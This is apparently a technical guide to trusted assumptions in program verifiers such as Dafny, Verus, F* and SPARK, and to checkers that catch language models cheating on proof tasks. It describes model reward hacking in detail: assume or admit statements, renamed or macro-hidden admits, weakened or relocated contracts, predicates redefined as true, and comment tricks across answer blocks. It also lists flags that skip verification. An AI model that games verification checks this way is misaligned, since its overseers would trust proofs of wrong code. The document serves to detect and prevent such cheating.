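The easiest precaution is to assume less about the external function. A programmer might give a clock function the postcondition that each reading is at least as late as the previous one. This is false on a computer whose clock can be set back. If the caller only writes the time to a log, the programmer can omit the postcondition.

Where the caller does need a strong guarantee, a verified wrapper can check the result of the external code:

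```dafny
method {:extern} FastMax(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := FastMax(a);
  expect forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m;
  expect exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m;
}
```

The specification of `FastMax` doesn't constrain its result, so the proof of `Max` depends on the two `expect` statements. If `FastMax` returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], the program halts before `Gap` can use the value. The proof still assumes that `FastMax` returns and does not modify the array. Checking the maximum takes about as long as computing it, so this wrapper is of little use except as an illustration. For other problems, checking is much faster than computing. For example, finding the factors of a large number is slow,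 but a wrapper can quickly multiply them to check the result.

Dafny can also insert run-time checks automatically. The compiler option `--test-assumptions Externs`, introduced in Dafny 4.0 (2023), checks the contracts on externally defined code and halts the program if a check fails, as a failed `expect` would. If `Max` were an external function returning 0, the check would fail on [5, 3, 7] because 5 is greater than 0, but it would pass on [0, -4], where 0 is the right answer. The option is for external code, so it would not help with the `{:verify false}` version at the start of this section. SPARK's run-time contract checks can serve the same purpose for an unanalysed Ada body.

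Some contracts cannot be checked at run time. They may mention ghost variables, which the compiler erases, or properties that no single output can confirm, such as the unpredictability of a random number. Halting the program when a check fails may also be unacceptable, for instance in software that controls an aircraft.

Testing before release can find errors without halting a program in service, but it covers only the inputs tried. *A toolkit for automated testing of Dafny* describes DTest, which generates tests that assert at run time the postconditions verified in Dafny. It is intended partly to raise confidence in the specifications of external libraries. HAMR's documentation also argues for testing Verus code marked `external_body`, such as logging helpers and the layer that calls functions in other languages, because only testing checks it.

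### When unverified code calls verified code

The correct `Max` can also fail if an unverified program calls it. Dafny proved that reading `a[0]` is safe by assuming `a.Length > 0`, but it never checked the C# caller. If that caller passes an empty array, the read is out of range and C# raises an exception. Violating a precondition can also produce a wrong answer without any error. For example, a verified binary search that requires a sorted array may report that an element is absent from an unsorted array that contains it.

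The consequences can be worse in Verus, where a proof can replace a safety check. Rust's standard vector checks every index at run time and stops the program if it is out of range. Verus' *Memory safety is conditional on verification* shows a possible `index` function that omits this check because its precondition requires a valid index. An unverified caller that passes a bad index would cause undefined behaviour, meaning the program could then do anything. The function is also marked `external_body`, so Verus does not check its body, and memory safety depends on the body being correct as well as on unverified callers passing valid indexes.

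Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code* recommends giving public functions no preconditions where possible. Instead, an outer function can test the inner function's precondition and call it only if the test succeeds. For `Max`, the outer function would return `None` for an empty vector and the largest element otherwise, and Verus would prove that the test is sufficient. The programmer can mark the inner function `unsafe` so that outside callers must acknowledge the risk. The option `-V check-safe-api` checks whether a crate is safe to call from any unverified Rust code that does not use `unsafe`.

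Dafny 4.7 added warnings for declarations exported to other code that have preconditions or restricted input types, and for imported declarations that have postconditions or restricted output types. For example, `nat` is restricted to non-negative integers, but a caller in another language may be able to pass a negative number. The flag `--allow-external-contracts` silences these warnings.

A run-time test at the boundary takes time even when the caller is verified and has already proved the condition. Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, considered compiling every precondition into a test automatically, but rejected the idea because nested calls would repeat the same tests and some conditions cannot run as code. They proposed a clause called `recommends` as an alternative to `requires`. Verified callers must still prove the condition, but the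 function's proof cannot assume it. The programmer writes the test by hand, in whatever form suits the code, and the verifier checks that the function throws an exception and changes nothing whenever the condition is false. With `recommends a.Length > 0`, a `Max` function that forgot to test for an empty array would fail verification.

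## Tools that list unproved assumptions

All four verifiers can list some of the assumptions they accepted without proof. None of these lists is complete, so people who accept proofs from language models often add their own checker.

### What the verifiers report

For the `Max` that returns 0 after `assume false`, Dafny's warning about the unmarked assumption looks like this:

```
Max.dfy(7,2): Warning: assume statement has no {:axiom} annotation
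```

Unless the user passes `--allow-warnings`, a warning makes the command return a failing exit code, the number that tells a script whether a command succeeded. Marking the statement `{:axiom}` silences the warning, but Dafny also has a separate command that lists marked and unmarked assumptions alike:

```
dafny audit Max.dfy --report-file:audit.md
```

For the versions of `Max` in the earlier sections, the report would contain these findings:

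| Version of `Max` | Finding | Remedy in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| ends with `assume false` | an `assume` statement in a body | prove the fact, or check it at run time with `expect` |
| calls `HasMaximum` | a lemma marked `{:axiom}` | write a proof |
| has `{:verify false}` | a declaration that the verifier skips | remove the attribute and write a proof |
| has a loop without a body | an assumed loop invariant | write the body |
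| is external, with a contract | a contract on code outside Dafny | test the code against the contract |
| has `decreases *` | a method that may not terminate | confirm that this is intentional |

The audit also lists declarations that have postconditions but no body, and `forall` statements without a body. A `forall` statement normally proves a fact for every value of a variable, but without a body it assumes the fact.

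The audit only type-checks the program, so a `Max` whose postconditions Dafny cannot prove may still get a clean report. The audit lists an external method only if the method has a contract. `FastMax` has none, so the report would omit it, although the proof of its wrapper still depends on assumptions about it. The manual's list of findings has no entry for `{:only}` or for `y :| assume P`. The exit code is normally 0 even when the audit finds something, so a script that checks only the exit code will miss the findings.

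Dafny's older command-line interface also has an option, `-noCheating:1`, that treats every `assume` as an `assert`. With this option, `Max` would fail verification at `assume false`.

Verus has a `--no-cheating` mode that flags `assume` statements. In a normal run, Verus prints `1 verified, 0 errors` for a function whether its proof is complete or consists of `assume(false)`. The Verus reference mentions the mode in its description of `proof_note`, an attribute that attaches a comment to an assertion or assumption. When the mode flags an `assume`, the error message includes the comment, as it does for a failed proof. The reference does not list the other constructs that the mode flags, but a team can test it on a file with one example of each construct it wants to catch.

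The corresponding command in F\* is `fstar.exe --report_assumes error Max.fst`. F\*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a chapter on working with coding agents, says the command can report any use of an escape hatch such as `assume` or `admit` as an error. The chapter does not mention whether this includes `--admit_smt_queries true`, so that also needs testing.

GNATprove, according to AdaCore, prints messages by default only for warnings and unproved checks. A check that the programmer has justified by hand is neither, so it appears only in the summary file, `gnatprove.out`. A shortened summary for a package containing `Max` might look like this (the numbers are invented):

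```
                       Total   Flow   Provers   Justified   Unproved
Initialization             6      6         .           .          .
Run-time Checks           14      .        13           1          .
Assertions                 6      .         6           .          .
Functional Contracts       2      .         2           .          .
Total                     28      6        21           1          0
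```

"Flow" counts the checks that GNATprove settled by tracking how data moves through the program, without a solver. adacovex is a third-party tool that grades GNATprove results. Its guide, *Proving and writing SPARK proofs*, calculates the number of proved checks by subtracting the justified and unproved ones from the total, which gives 27 here. A programmer justified the remaining check.

The table has no column for `pragma Assume`, and it omits bodies that GNATprove did not analyse. If somebody set `SPARK_Mode` to `Off` for the body of `Max`, the total would fall and the number of unproved checks would stay at 0. adacovex does not lower a project's grade for such bodies, so a reader has to compare the total with an earlier run's to notice the change.

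### The cheat checker in the Verus guide

The Verus guide to writing proofs with language models recommends a cheat checker, a program that compares the model's output with the original file. Its table lists five kinds of cheating, shown here with the method that finds each one:

| Kind of cheating | Effect | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| using `assume()` or `admit()` | Verus accepts a property without proof | text search |
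| adding `external_body` | Verus skips a function's body | text search |
| adding `axiom` | Verus accepts a lemma without proof | text search |
| changing the specification | a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition | parser |
| changing the executable code | different behaviour, slower code or code that is harder to read | parser |

The first three require a distinctive word, so the checker can search the text that the model added for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom`. The other two can use any words, so this search can miss them.

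Suppose the task is a version of `max` that returns `None` for an empty vector, and the model adds the line `v.len() > 0,`. The line is an ordinary proof annotation if it falls under a loop's `invariant` keyword, but under the function's `requires` keyword it excludes the empty vector, which the function was supposed to handle. The keyword may be several lines above the added line. A parser can tell which clause contains the line because it turns the file into a tree of functions, clauses and statements.

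To check executable code, the program can remove the proof annotations from both trees and compare what remains. If the model changed `v[i] > m` to `v[i] < m`, the stripped trees differ. If it added only invariants and assertions, they match. Checkers can compare specifications in a similar way, as the next section explains.

A checker that compares a model's file with the original task but ignores proof annotations cannot detect an assumption inside one. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which uses language-model agents to write Verus proofs, started with such a checker, lynette. Lynette would have accepted `proof { admit(); }` because the task itself was unchanged, so the researchers added a second check to reject bypass constructs that appear in the model's file but not in the task.

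### Text search and parsed checks

A plain text search for `assume` produces false alarms. It would reject a proof with the comment "no need to assume anything here", or one that uses a variable called `assumed_rate`. A parser avoids both, because it discards comments and distinguishes a variable name from a call.

But a parser can miss things that a text search finds. *TLA-Verus* gives two examples, which amount to this:

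```rust
use vstd::pervasive::admit as shh;
proof { shh(); }

macro_rules! m { () => { assume(false) } }
proof { m!(); }
```

The first example gives `admit` another name, `shh`, so a check for calls to `admit` misses it unless the check also works out what `shh` refers to. The second hides the assumption in a macro, a piece of code that the compiler pastes in wherever the macro's name appears. Rust parsers usually leave a macro's body as unprocessed words and symbols, so a search of the syntax tree for calls to `assume` would find nothing. Both examples still contain the forbidden word, so a checker can get most of the benefit of both methods by removing comments and then searching for whole words everywhere else, including import lines and macro bodies.

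The word list also has to be complete. A search for the guide's four words would miss `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`, which allowed the endless loop in `spin`. It would also miss `external_fn_specification`, which Verus' chapter on assumptions lists as another way to give an unverified function a contract.

If the checker examines only the file containing `Max`, a model can evade it by putting `HasMaximum` in a new file and importing it. But a checker that is equally strict with every file rejects libraries that contain legitimate axioms. Bakšys and colleagues permit axioms only in their two library files. Their validator reads Dafny's messages in a JSON format that records each message's source file. When the validator rejects a solution, it reports the faulty construct or clause to the model so that the model can try again.

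The original author may also have used bypass constructs in the file that the model edits. If the file contains a printing function marked `external_body`, a checker that bans that keyword will reject even a correct proof. Di and colleagues therefore locate the keywords in both the original file and the model's output and look for additions.

The checker should compare the full text of each assumption and the function that contains it, not just the number of keywords. A model could change an existing `assume(x >= 0)` to `assume(false)`, or delete one assumption and add another elsewhere, without changing the count.

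*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write verified software in the proof assistant Lean, removes most of these opportunities before it checks anything. The agent works in a full copy of the repository, but the grader inserts only the text between certain markers into a fresh copy of the original, discarding all other changes. For each scored theorem, the grader then runs Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms the proof depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and compares them with a list of permitted axioms. An alias or a macro cannot hide an axiom from this command, because Lean works from the finished proof rather than the source text. `dafny audit` lists the assumptions in a program but doesn't trace which of them the proof of `Max` uses.

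### Why the command must be fixed

An agent that chooses how to run the verifier can get a successful result without changing the code. In Dafny, `--no-verify` lets a program compile without verification, `--library` excludes a file from verification, and `--filter-symbol` limits which declarations Dafny checks. A strict project file does not prevent this, because command-line options override it, and when an option appears twice, the later one usually takes effect. The command should therefore be in a script that the model cannot edit and that runs after the model has finished. Rerunning the verifier from a fixed script also makes it unnecessary to check whether the agent called `fstar.exe` with the command it was given, which is one of the audit questions in the F\* chapter.

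Source files can contain settings too. A Dafny module can have an `{:options}` attribute, and an F\* file can enable `--admit_smt_queries`. In SPARK, `pragma Warnings` can suppress a selected warning, such as the one about a `pragma Assume` that is always false. According to AdaCore, `--warnings=off` on the command line disables even warnings that the user enabled explicitly, but not those promoted to errors with the `-D` switch.

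The command must also name the right files, because Dafny by default verifies only the files listed on the command line. Dafny's *Cautionary Tales*, a wiki page about users' mistakes, describes a file `TopLevel.dfy` that includes `A.dfy`. If somebody breaks a lemma in `A.dfy` and verifies only `TopLevel.dfy`, Dafny assumes that the proofs in `A.dfy` still hold and reports no errors. The option `--verify-included-files` makes Dafny also check included files, except those marked as libraries.

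"0 errors" means little without the number of items verified, because an empty file also has no errors. If the previous run verified 40 functions and this one verified 25, somebody should find out what happened to the other 15. A script can also check that every required function appears by name in the verification log.

An unchanged function count does not rule out assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports 16 functions and nine `assume` statements for a doubly linked list that a researcher verified by hand while learning Verus. The statements assume that every node is still reachable after an operation changes the list. Anyone who saw only the function count might think that Verus had proved this property.

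### Tests for contradictory assumptions

A list of assumptions does not show whether they are consistent. One way to test this is to insert `assert false` at a point in the program and run the verifier. If the assertion passes, the facts at that point contradict each other. In the version of `Max` that calls `HasMaximum` on an empty array, Dafny would prove `assert false` on the line after the call. The cause of a contradiction may be harmless, such as a branch that no input can reach. Each path should contain only one such assertion at a time, because a failed `assert false` makes every later one pass.

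If Dafny cannot prove `false`, the assumptions may still contradict each other. The solver may have run out of time or missed the proof, or the contradiction may lie elsewhere. In the version of `Max` with `assume false` at the end of its loop body, Dafny can prove `false` inside the loop, just after the assumption, but not after the loop, where the invariant is consistent. The test also misses a false axiom such as `HasMaximum` until a caller triggers the contradiction, and it never detects the copied postconditions.

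With the `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` flag, Dafny can look for contradictions without inserted assertions. The solver proves a goal by showing that the assumptions and the negated goal cannot all be true. It can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of those statements that cannot all be true. If the core does not include the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other, and the same proof would have worked for any goal.

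Dafny (2023) introduced the option using the example of a method, `Find`, that has no body and promises an index `i` with `start < i < end`. The contract looks plausible, but a caller passes 0 and 1, and no integer lies between them. Dafny can therefore prove a false assertion about the result, and the option produces a warning.

An open pull request for Verus, meaning a proposed change that the project has not yet accepted, would add a similar check called `-V check-vacuity`. It modifies the rules for assumptions and assertions by giving each statement a Boolean switch:

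```
assume H   becomes   (v ==> H) ==> rest
assert G   becomes   (a && G) && rest
```

Verus sets all the switches to true and gets back from the solver a list of those used in the proof. If `v` is false, `v ==> H` is true whatever H is, so the assumption has no effect. For an assertion, the solver works with the negated goal, and the negation of `a && G` is `!a || !G`. If `a` is false, this is true whatever G is, so the solver needs `a` only if the proof uses the goal.

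The pull request's example is a lemma that requires `x > 10` and `x < 5` and ensures `x == 42`. The core contains the switches for the two preconditions but not the one for `x == 42`, so Verus would report that the proof is vacuous, meaning it succeeds only because its assumptions are contradictory. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025), which formalises the method, argues that any verifier based on weakest preconditions could adopt it. Certora's verifier has a related test, described in *Rule Sanity Checks*, which flags a rule that requires both `x > 2` and `x < 1`.

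A core may include statements that the proof did not need, so Dafny's check and the proposed one for Verus can both miss contradictions. In the Dafny developers' experiments, Dafny's analysis added about 30 percent to verification time, and they warn that it can make fragile proofs fail. It also flags deliberate proofs by contradiction. A programmer can silence the warning for such a proof with the attribute `{:contradiction}`, so a cheat checker should also search for that attribute.

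The same analysis can help find a false assumption that contradicts nothing. If the user adds `--log-format text`, Dafny lists the parts of the program that the proof did not use. For the `Max` that assumes its own postconditions, the list should include the line `m := 0`, because the proof does not use the value of `m`. A person should review any proof about a result that does not depend on the line that computes the result.

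### A rule for one repository

Many projects use continuous integration, a service that runs a fixed set of checks on every proposed change and blocks the change if any check fails. Suppose a Dafny repository has two folders, `src` and `trusted`. A language model may edit `src`, which contains `Max` and `Gap` and no assumptions. People maintain `trusted`, which contains the audit report, the script below, and all the code with approved assumptions.

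The service starts from a fresh copy of the main branch and copies in only the `src` folder from the submission, much as *Vero*'s grader does. It then runs this script:

```bash
set -e
shopt -s globstar
files=(src/**/*.dfy trusted/**/*.dfy)

if grep -rnwE 'assume|contradiction|options' src; then exit 1; fi

dafny verify --warn-contradictory-assumptions \
  --allow-external-contracts "${files[@]}"

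dafny audit --report-file:trusted/audit.md --compare-report "${files[@]}"
```

The first line stops the script when a command fails. The next two collect every Dafny file, so a new file cannot be left out of verification. The `grep` line searches `src` for three words. One of them, `assume`, covers `y :| assume P`, which is not among the audit's listed findings. Banning these words is reasonable because `src` already had no assumptions. The ban will sometimes reject a harmless comment or variable name, which the model can change.

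`dafny verify` fails on any warning, including one about contradictory assumptions. The option `--allow-external-contracts` exempts contracts on external code, since the audit already lists them. `dafny audit` with `--compare-report` compares its findings with the approved report and fails if they differ. A further step, not shown, reads the verification log and fails if `Max` or `Gap` is missing, because a submission that deleted both could pass all the other checks.

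A second file in `trusted` gives a reason for each approved assumption:

| Declaration | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Now`, external | the time it returns is not negative | The operating system supplies the time, and a run-time check tests each value. |
| `ScaleOrder`, lemma | if `x <= y` and `0 <= z`, then `x * z <= y * z` | This is ordinary algebra, but the solver timed out on it. Delete the axiom when somebody writes a proof. |

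To add an assumption, a person puts it in `trusted`, writes the reason, regenerates the report and has a colleague approve the change. Anyone who removes an assumption must also regenerate the report, because the removal changes it. The model must not be able to edit `trusted`, because the audit identifies an assumption by its declaration and kind. If the model deleted `0 <= z` from `ScaleOrder`, the lemma would become false, but the report might not change.

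Several earlier versions of `Max` would now fail:

| Submission | Result |
|---|---|
| `assume false`, with or without `{:axiom}` | `grep` finds the word |
| `{:verify false}` on `Max` | the audit report differs |
| `HasMaximum` as an axiom in a new file | the audit report differs |
| a loop without a body | the audit report differs |
| an endless loop under `decreases *` | the audit report differs |

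The `Max` that returns 0 under the contract `ensures 0 <= m` passes the whole script if no other code relies on the stronger contract. Dafny proves it without assumptions, so the audit report stays the same.

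## Changing the specification that was given

The script in the previous section compares assumptions but not contracts, so it misses a weakened postcondition. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di and colleagues say that changing the given specification was the most common kind of cheating they saw when models wrote Verus proofs, but they give no counts.

### Edits to `Max` that let a wrong program verify

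For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the verifier has to prove

```
P  ==>  wp(body, Q)
```

An edit makes verification easier if it weakens the postcondition Q or strengthens the precondition P. To weaken Q, a model can delete the `forall` clause, which says that every element is at most `m`. The body `m := a[0]` then verifies, even though it returns 5 for [5, 3, 7]. To strengthen P, the model can change `a.Length > 0` to `a.Length == 1`. The same body then satisfies both original postconditions, because an array's only element is also its largest. If the model changes the precondition to `requires false`, any body verifies.

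Verifying a caller would expose these edits. The verifier needs the `forall` clause to prove that `Gap`'s result is not negative, and it cannot prove that `Gap`'s array has length 1. But many benchmark tasks consist of a single method that nothing else calls.

Di and colleagues show a single edit that weakens Q and strengthens P. The task is a Verus lemma that should prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below `bound` is finite and has `bound` elements. The model deleted the keyword `ensures`, so the two conclusions became part of the `requires` list above them. The lemma then had no postcondition to prove, and any caller would have to prove the two facts that the lemma was supposed to establish. The same deletion would fail in `max`, because its postconditions mention the result `m`, which does not exist yet when the precondition applies.

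As with `largest` earlier, the model can also leave the contract alone and change a definition that it uses, here a predicate:

```dafny
predicate IsMax(a: array<int>, m: int)
  reads a
{
  true
}

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures IsMax(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The original `IsMax` contained the `forall` and `exists` conditions. With `IsMax` redefined as `true`, a caller that needs `a[0] <= m` would no longer verify. A caller that only repeats `ensures IsMax(a, m)` in its own contract would still verify, but its guarantee would be just as empty. In a precondition, redefining a predicate as `false` is what makes the task trivial. Redefining it as `true` makes the task harder, since the method must then handle every input.

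Other parts of a method's declaration also affect what Dafny must prove. Each edit below leaves the `requires` and `ensures` lines of `Max` exactly as they were:

| Edit | Wrong body that can now verify | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `IsMax` becomes `true` | returns 0 | [5, 3, 7] gives 0 |
| the parameter type `array<int>` becomes `array<nat>` | starts the search from 0 instead of `a[0]` | [-5, -3] gives 0 |
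| the model adds `modifies a` | sets every element to 0 and returns 0 | the caller's data is gone |
| the model adds `decreases *` | loops forever | the method never returns |

The `modifies` edit works because the postconditions describe the array as it is when the method returns, and 0 is the largest element in an array of zeros.

When the task also supplies the executable code, the model can change that instead. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example with a loop that moves the elements no larger than `p` to the front of an array. The original code sets `b := a + 1` before the loop. If `a` equals `n`, `b` starts at `n + 1`, so the obvious invariant `a <= b <= n` fails on entry, and a correct proof needs an invariant that allows for this case. The model instead changed the line to `b := a`, which makes the obvious invariant true on entry. The proof is now about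 a different program, whose loop moves `a` past the element at index `a` if that element is no larger than `p`. The original loop never examined that element.

Under a complete contract, an edit to the code can slow the program but cannot make the result wrong, whereas a partial contract also allows the edit to change the result.

### Checking the clauses

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) set an early rule against changing the specification. It collected 782 verified programs, removed the invariants and assertions, and asked models to put them back. The prompt told the models never to modify the given lines. A solution counted as a success if Dafny verified it, it kept all `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and it did not use `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. Each model had up to ten attempts per program and saw Dafny's error messages after a failure. Claude 3 Opus did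 best, succeeding on about 68 percent of the programs. About 27 percent of the programs verified with nothing put back.

The success rule is narrower than the prompt. It protects only two kinds of clause, so it covers none of the edits in the table, and it relies on the model following the prompt to keep the executable code unchanged. In one of the benchmark's examples, a binary search, the first postcondition applies only if the returned index lies inside the array, and the second only if the index is -1. A body that returns -2 therefore satisfies both without searching. This gap is harmless while the code stays fixed, because the original never returns -2, but a model that could replace the body could satisfy the same contract with one line.

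### Stripping the annotations and comparing the rest

Banerjee and colleagues argue that ad hoc checks like the one in DafnyBench miss corner cases and so cannot guarantee that a passing proof is about the original program. Earlier systems had the model write out the whole program again with annotations added, so it could alter any line in the process. They did this because it is awkward to specify where separate annotations belong when loops are nested or assertions appear in several places.

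Their checker extends the comparison described earlier for executable code to the whole program. It strips the annotations with Dafny's own parser and requires the rest to be identical to the original. If the model changed `a.Length > 0` to `a.Length == 1`, the changed clause remains after stripping, and the programs differ. The same is true of a new parameter type, a `modifies` clause, an altered predicate or `b := a`. The checker needs no list of forbidden edits, because any edit outside the annotations makes the comparison fail.

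The result depends on what counts as an annotation. An ordinary `decreases` clause helps prove termination and is safe to remove. A checker that also removed `decreases *` would miss the endless loop, and one that removed `assume` statements would have the same gap as lynette.

Stripping by text search also damages programs. The original DafnyBench scripts removed only part of some multi-line invariants, leaving fragments that did not compile. Banerjee and colleagues found compilation errors in 70 of the 782 programs and used their parser-based tool to produce correct versions. This alone raised the share of verified programs by 3.6 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

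The full DafnyPro system also deletes invariants that the proof does not need and gives the model general proof hints. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it verified 86 percent of DafnyBench. The paper suggests cheating inflated earlier published scores, but it gives no count of the solutions its checker rejected, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Comparing specifications by hash

Di and colleagues compare only the specifications. Their checker parses the original file and the model's output into syntax trees and computes an MD5 hash of each function's specification. An MD5 hash is a 128-bit number calculated from a text, and two different texts practically never share one unless somebody constructs them to.

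Take the condition `v[k] <= m` from the Verus version of `max`. In the tree, the comparison has three children: the expression `v[k]`, the symbol `<=` and the name `m`. The expression `v[k]` has the children `v` and `k` (the brackets are left out here). The algorithm hashes the text of each leaf. For every other node, it hashes the name of the node's type and joins on the hashes of its children:

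```
T(v)          =  md5("v")
T(k)          =  md5("k")
T(v[k])       =  md5("index") | T(v) | T(k)
T(v[k] <= m)  =  md5("comparison") | T(v[k]) | md5("<=") | md5("m")
```

Suppose the model changes `v[k]` to `v[0]`. The clause still begins with `forall`, but it now requires only that the first element be at most `m`, so a body that returns the first element verifies. In the tree, `md5("0")` replaces `md5("k")`. That changes the hashes of the expression, the comparison, and so on up to the whole specification. If the model only adds spaces or line breaks, the leaves and their hashes stay the same.

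The algorithm then goes through the functions of the original file one at a time:

1. Look for a function with the same name in the model's output. If there is none, reject the output.
2. Compute the hash of both specifications. If they differ, reject the output.
3. If every function passes, accept.

The hash comparison ignores functions that appear only in the output, so the model may add helper lemmas. In the lemma about the set, deleting `ensures` removes a node and moves its contents under `requires`, so the hash changes even though every condition is still in the file word for word.

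The published pseudocode leaves some choices to whoever implements it, including the meaning of the symbol `|`. If it means writing the hashes one after another, the algorithm works as described. In many programming languages, though, `|` is a bitwise "or", which sets a bit to 1 if it is 1 in either number. The order of the hashes would then make no difference, so swapping the two sides of a comparison would go undetected. Also, each bit of a hash is 1 about half the time, so after 20 hashes are combined, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about one in a million. Almost all specifications of ordinary length would therefore have the same hash, made up entirely of ones.

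The pseudocode also does not define what belongs to a function's specification. If the specification includes only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, a model can redefine a predicate as `true` without changing any hash. An implementation should hash the whole body of a `spec` function, since the body is the definition. It should also look functions up by both type and name, because two Rust types in one file may each have a method called `valid`. The comparison does not cover executable code, and the paper's other two anti-cheating policies concern added assumptions and endless loops.

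### What an exact comparison wrongly rejects

Two specifications can mean the same thing and have different trees. A checker that demands identical trees rejects all of these harmless edits:

- renaming the variable `k` to `j` throughout a `forall` clause
- writing `m >= v[k]` for `v[k] <= m`
- swapping the two postconditions, or joining them with `&&`
- adding a trigger, which tells the solver when to use a `forall` fact and does not alter its meaning
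- adding a comma after the last clause, if the parser keeps commas as leaves

A model can avoid these rejections by copying the contract exactly, so a wrong rejection usually wastes only one attempt. There is good reason to prefer an overly strict check to a lenient one, because a wrong acceptance leaves a false proof in the repository.

Some rejections are harder to avoid. Suppose `Max` calls an existing method `Larger(x, y)` whose contract guarantees only that the result is at least `x` and at least `y`. This is too weak to prove the `exists` postcondition of `Max`, because the contract allows a result that is neither `x` nor `y`. The proof needs `Larger` to have a further postcondition, that the result equals `x` or `y`. Adding this postcondition strengthens the contract, and the body of `Larger` already satisfies it. If the code of `Max` is fixed and the checker also forbids changes to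 the contract of `Larger`, no valid solution exists.

What matters is whether the new contract is at least as strong as the old one. Let P and Q be the original precondition and postcondition, and P' and Q' the model's. The new contract is acceptable if

```
P  ==>  P'
P && Q'  ==>  Q
```

The first line requires the method to accept every input that the original precondition allowed, and the second requires its results to satisfy the original postcondition. The first line fails for an array of length 3 if P' is `a.Length == 1`, and the second fails if Q' omits the `forall` clause.

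Dafny can prove both lines itself. In the repository described earlier, a person can add this method to the `trusted` folder, which the model cannot edit:

```dafny
method CheckedMax(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := Max(a);
}
```

To verify the call, Dafny must derive the precondition of `Max` from `a.Length > 0`, and the two original postconditions from the current postconditions of `Max`. The version of `Max` with `ensures 0 <= m`, which passed the whole script, now causes an error in `CheckedMax`, as does every edit in the table. `CheckedMax` writes out its conditions instead of using `IsMax`, has no `modifies` clause or `decreases *`, and passes an `array<int>`. Renaming variables or reordering clauses causes no error.

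The method requires a few lines for each important function, and the solver may fail to prove that two differently worded contracts agree. The method also does not check executable code that the contract does not describe, and it would not detect an `assume` inside `Max`, so the repository still needs its other checks.

### Keeping the specification out of the model's reply

A model cannot change a contract that it does not send back. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for 10,868 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a language model write verified code from a formal specification. The model sees the complete file but returns only a list of text blocks, one for each gap. A Dafny task normally has one gap above the specification for helper functions and lemmas, and another below it for the method body.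 A script checks the blocks for bypass constructs and inserts the blocks into the original template, and then the verifier checks the result. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts in total for most tasks.

This arrangement rules out deleted clauses, new preconditions and redefined predicates without comparing trees, and it accepts every way of writing the proof. Its weak point is where the model's text meets the fixed text. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated a trick in which the model opens a comment in one block and closes it in the next. For `Max`, the helper block would end with `/*`, and the body block would begin with `*/` followed by a new `Max` without postconditions. After insertion, the real contract would be inside a comment. They did not see any model do this. A checker can prevent it by parsing each block separately,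 since a block with an unfinished comment is not valid code.

Even when the model cannot change the specification, it can still copy the answer out of it. One of the benchmark's Dafny tasks asks for the number of multiples of `x` between `a` and `b`. The postcondition requires the result to equal `CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x)`, and the file defines that function by a formula. A method body that calls the function and returns its value meets the contract.

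To make this harder, the benchmark declares some of these functions as ghost functions. Dafny rejects a compiled method that takes its result from ghost code, so the direct call fails. This only partly works, because the model can copy the definition into an ordinary function under another name and prove that the two agree. Doing so defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to test whether models can write programs, though it is hardly a cheat for someone who wants working software, since the program returns the right number. Bursuc and colleagues put the responsibility on whoever writes the specification.

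They tested nine models, and 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one of them. They also reran DafnyBench with its original prompts and its original, weaker measure of success, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89 percent.

### Adding a model as a reviewer

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed checks with a language model that looks for cheating. One model, the proposer, writes a complete Dafny file. A script checks that all the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still present and searches for bypass constructs. Dafny then tries to verify the file, and a reviewer model reads it for tricks that the script cannot recognise, such as a predicate rewritten to be always true. After each failure, the proposer receives feedback on what failed, its previous attempt and a running summary of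 lessons from earlier attempts. It has up to 20 attempts per task.

The clause check is deliberately loose so that the proposer can write contracts for new helper methods and lemmas. It requires only that the new file contain every original clause, so it accepts adding `requires a.Length == 1` below `requires a.Length > 0`. Catching a strengthened precondition is left to the reviewer model or to the benchmark's rule that a solution may not modify the specification.

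On DafnyBench, AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7 percent. The same model verified 68.5 percent in a single attempt without the loop. DafnyPro's 86 percent is a less informative comparison because DafnyPro used older models. With GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting, AxDafny scored 88.9 percent under the usual rules and 92.0 percent when it could also add helper lemmas. Forbidding new lemmas may therefore lower the score by a few points, although some of the difference could be due to chance.

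Breen and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, LCB-Pro-Dafny, from 250 competitive programming problems. The model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof. AxDafny solved 56.4 percent of the problems, compared with 11.6 percent for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny's success rate fell from 75 percent on easy problems to 28 percent on hard ones.

The paper does not report how many files the reviewer model rejected, how often it was right, or what it missed. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the model adds much to the fixed checks. A model reviewer can recognise an edit that no rule describes, but it can also overlook one, so its verdict is not a proof.

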